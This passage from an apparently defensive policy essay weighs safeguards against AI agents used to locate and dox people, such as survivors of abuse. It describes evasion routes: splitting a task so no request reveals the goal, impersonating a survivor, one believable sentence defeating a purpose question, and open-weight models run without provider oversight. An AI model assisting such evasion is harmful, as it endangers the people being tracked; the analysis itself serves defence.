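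Survivors who want to know what others can find about them perhaps have the best reason to use an agent. In the *Profiling for Pennies* volunteer study, 80% of participants supported auditing their own exposure, and some used the results to unlink their accounts or stop posting on risky platforms.

An abuser could pretend to be a survivor and ask an agent what it can find about the survivor online, and might pass an identity check by using the survivor's phone. The agent can reduce this risk by not showing what it finds. A survivor already knows their own address, so they could enter it and the agent could say only whether it appears online, with a strict limit on the number of addresses anyone can try.

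Better still, the agent could ask the sites that list the survivor to remove the listings, without showing them to whoever made the request. If an abuser impersonated the survivor to start this process, there would be fewer listings as a result. Some sites would ask for proof of identity before removing anything, so the survivor would still have to do part of the work.

### What these safeguards cannot reach

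Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what any control in the model or the service can achieve. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, did about as well as the best closed models in AgentDoxx. Someone who runs a model on their own equipment chooses its instructions and tools, and no provider sees how they use it. Wen and Li therefore warn against assuming that a provider's safeguards will remain in place once others deploy a model independently.

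Safeguards in the popular products still help. A jealous spouse who acts on impulse will probably use whatever assistant is already on their phone, and many people won't set up an agent of their own. These safeguards will help less if someone packages an open-weight model into a simple app for finding people.

Search companies could still limit these agents. In AgentDoxx, every model that could search, including the open-weight ones, used the same commercial search service. Such a service could refuse to return people-search pages to automated customers, whichever model sent the query. It would also block some harmless searches, because it would see only the queries and not the user's purpose.

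Users can also divide a task so that no request reveals the goal. Wen and Li confirmed 43 matches among Anthropic's real interviews. Of these, 42 turned up when the researchers asked openly, and 27 turned up in runs where no request mentioned identifying anyone. Checking an account's whole record addresses this better than stricter refusals do, but if a user spreads the work over several companies, each has only part of the record.

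### Which measures to build first

This ranking is based on how easily a large provider could introduce each measure and how much it would protect people. The evidence is strongest for instructions and weakest for relaying and verification, where the ranking relies mainly on reasoning.

| Rank | Measure | Feasibility | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withhold private individuals' addresses, workplaces and routines | High | Large, especially for survivors who have moved |
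| 2 | Check the plan and search record as well as the answer | Fairly high | Large in the provider's own agents |
| 3 | Block face search, people-search sites and leaked data | High | Moderate |
| 4 | Watch for repeated searches for one person | Moderate | Moderate |
| 5 | Relay messages | Fairly low | Large for reunions, small elsewhere |
| 6 | Verify professional users | Fairly low | Small, but preserves useful work |
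| 7 | Rely on a privacy instruction alone | Very high | From none to large |
| 8 | Ask for a purpose | Very high | Small |

Withholding locations comes first because it doesn't require the agent to work out who is lying. The brother loses some help, but he can still use a tracing service. Checking the full record comes next because AgentDoxx showed how much an agent can reveal while leaving out the name. Without that check, withholding locations would often fail.

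Blocking an agent's access to certain tools is easy, and users would find it hard to talk the agent around the block, but much of the same information is available elsewhere. Account monitoring could catch persistent stalkers whom the other measures miss, but human reviewers would have to check for false alarms, and the monitoring records would have to be protected.

Relaying would rank higher if it took fewer resources, since it still gives honest searchers most of what they want. Verification mainly helps professionals keep access that the stricter measures would otherwise remove, so it makes sense to add it after those measures.

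A privacy instruction takes minutes to add, and every provider should probably use one. It ranks low on its own because it had almost no effect in IcebergExplorer but stopped GPT-5.6 Terra from naming people entirely. A provider can't know which result it will get without testing its own agent. Asking users for their purpose is just as easy, but a stalker can get past the question with one believable sentence.
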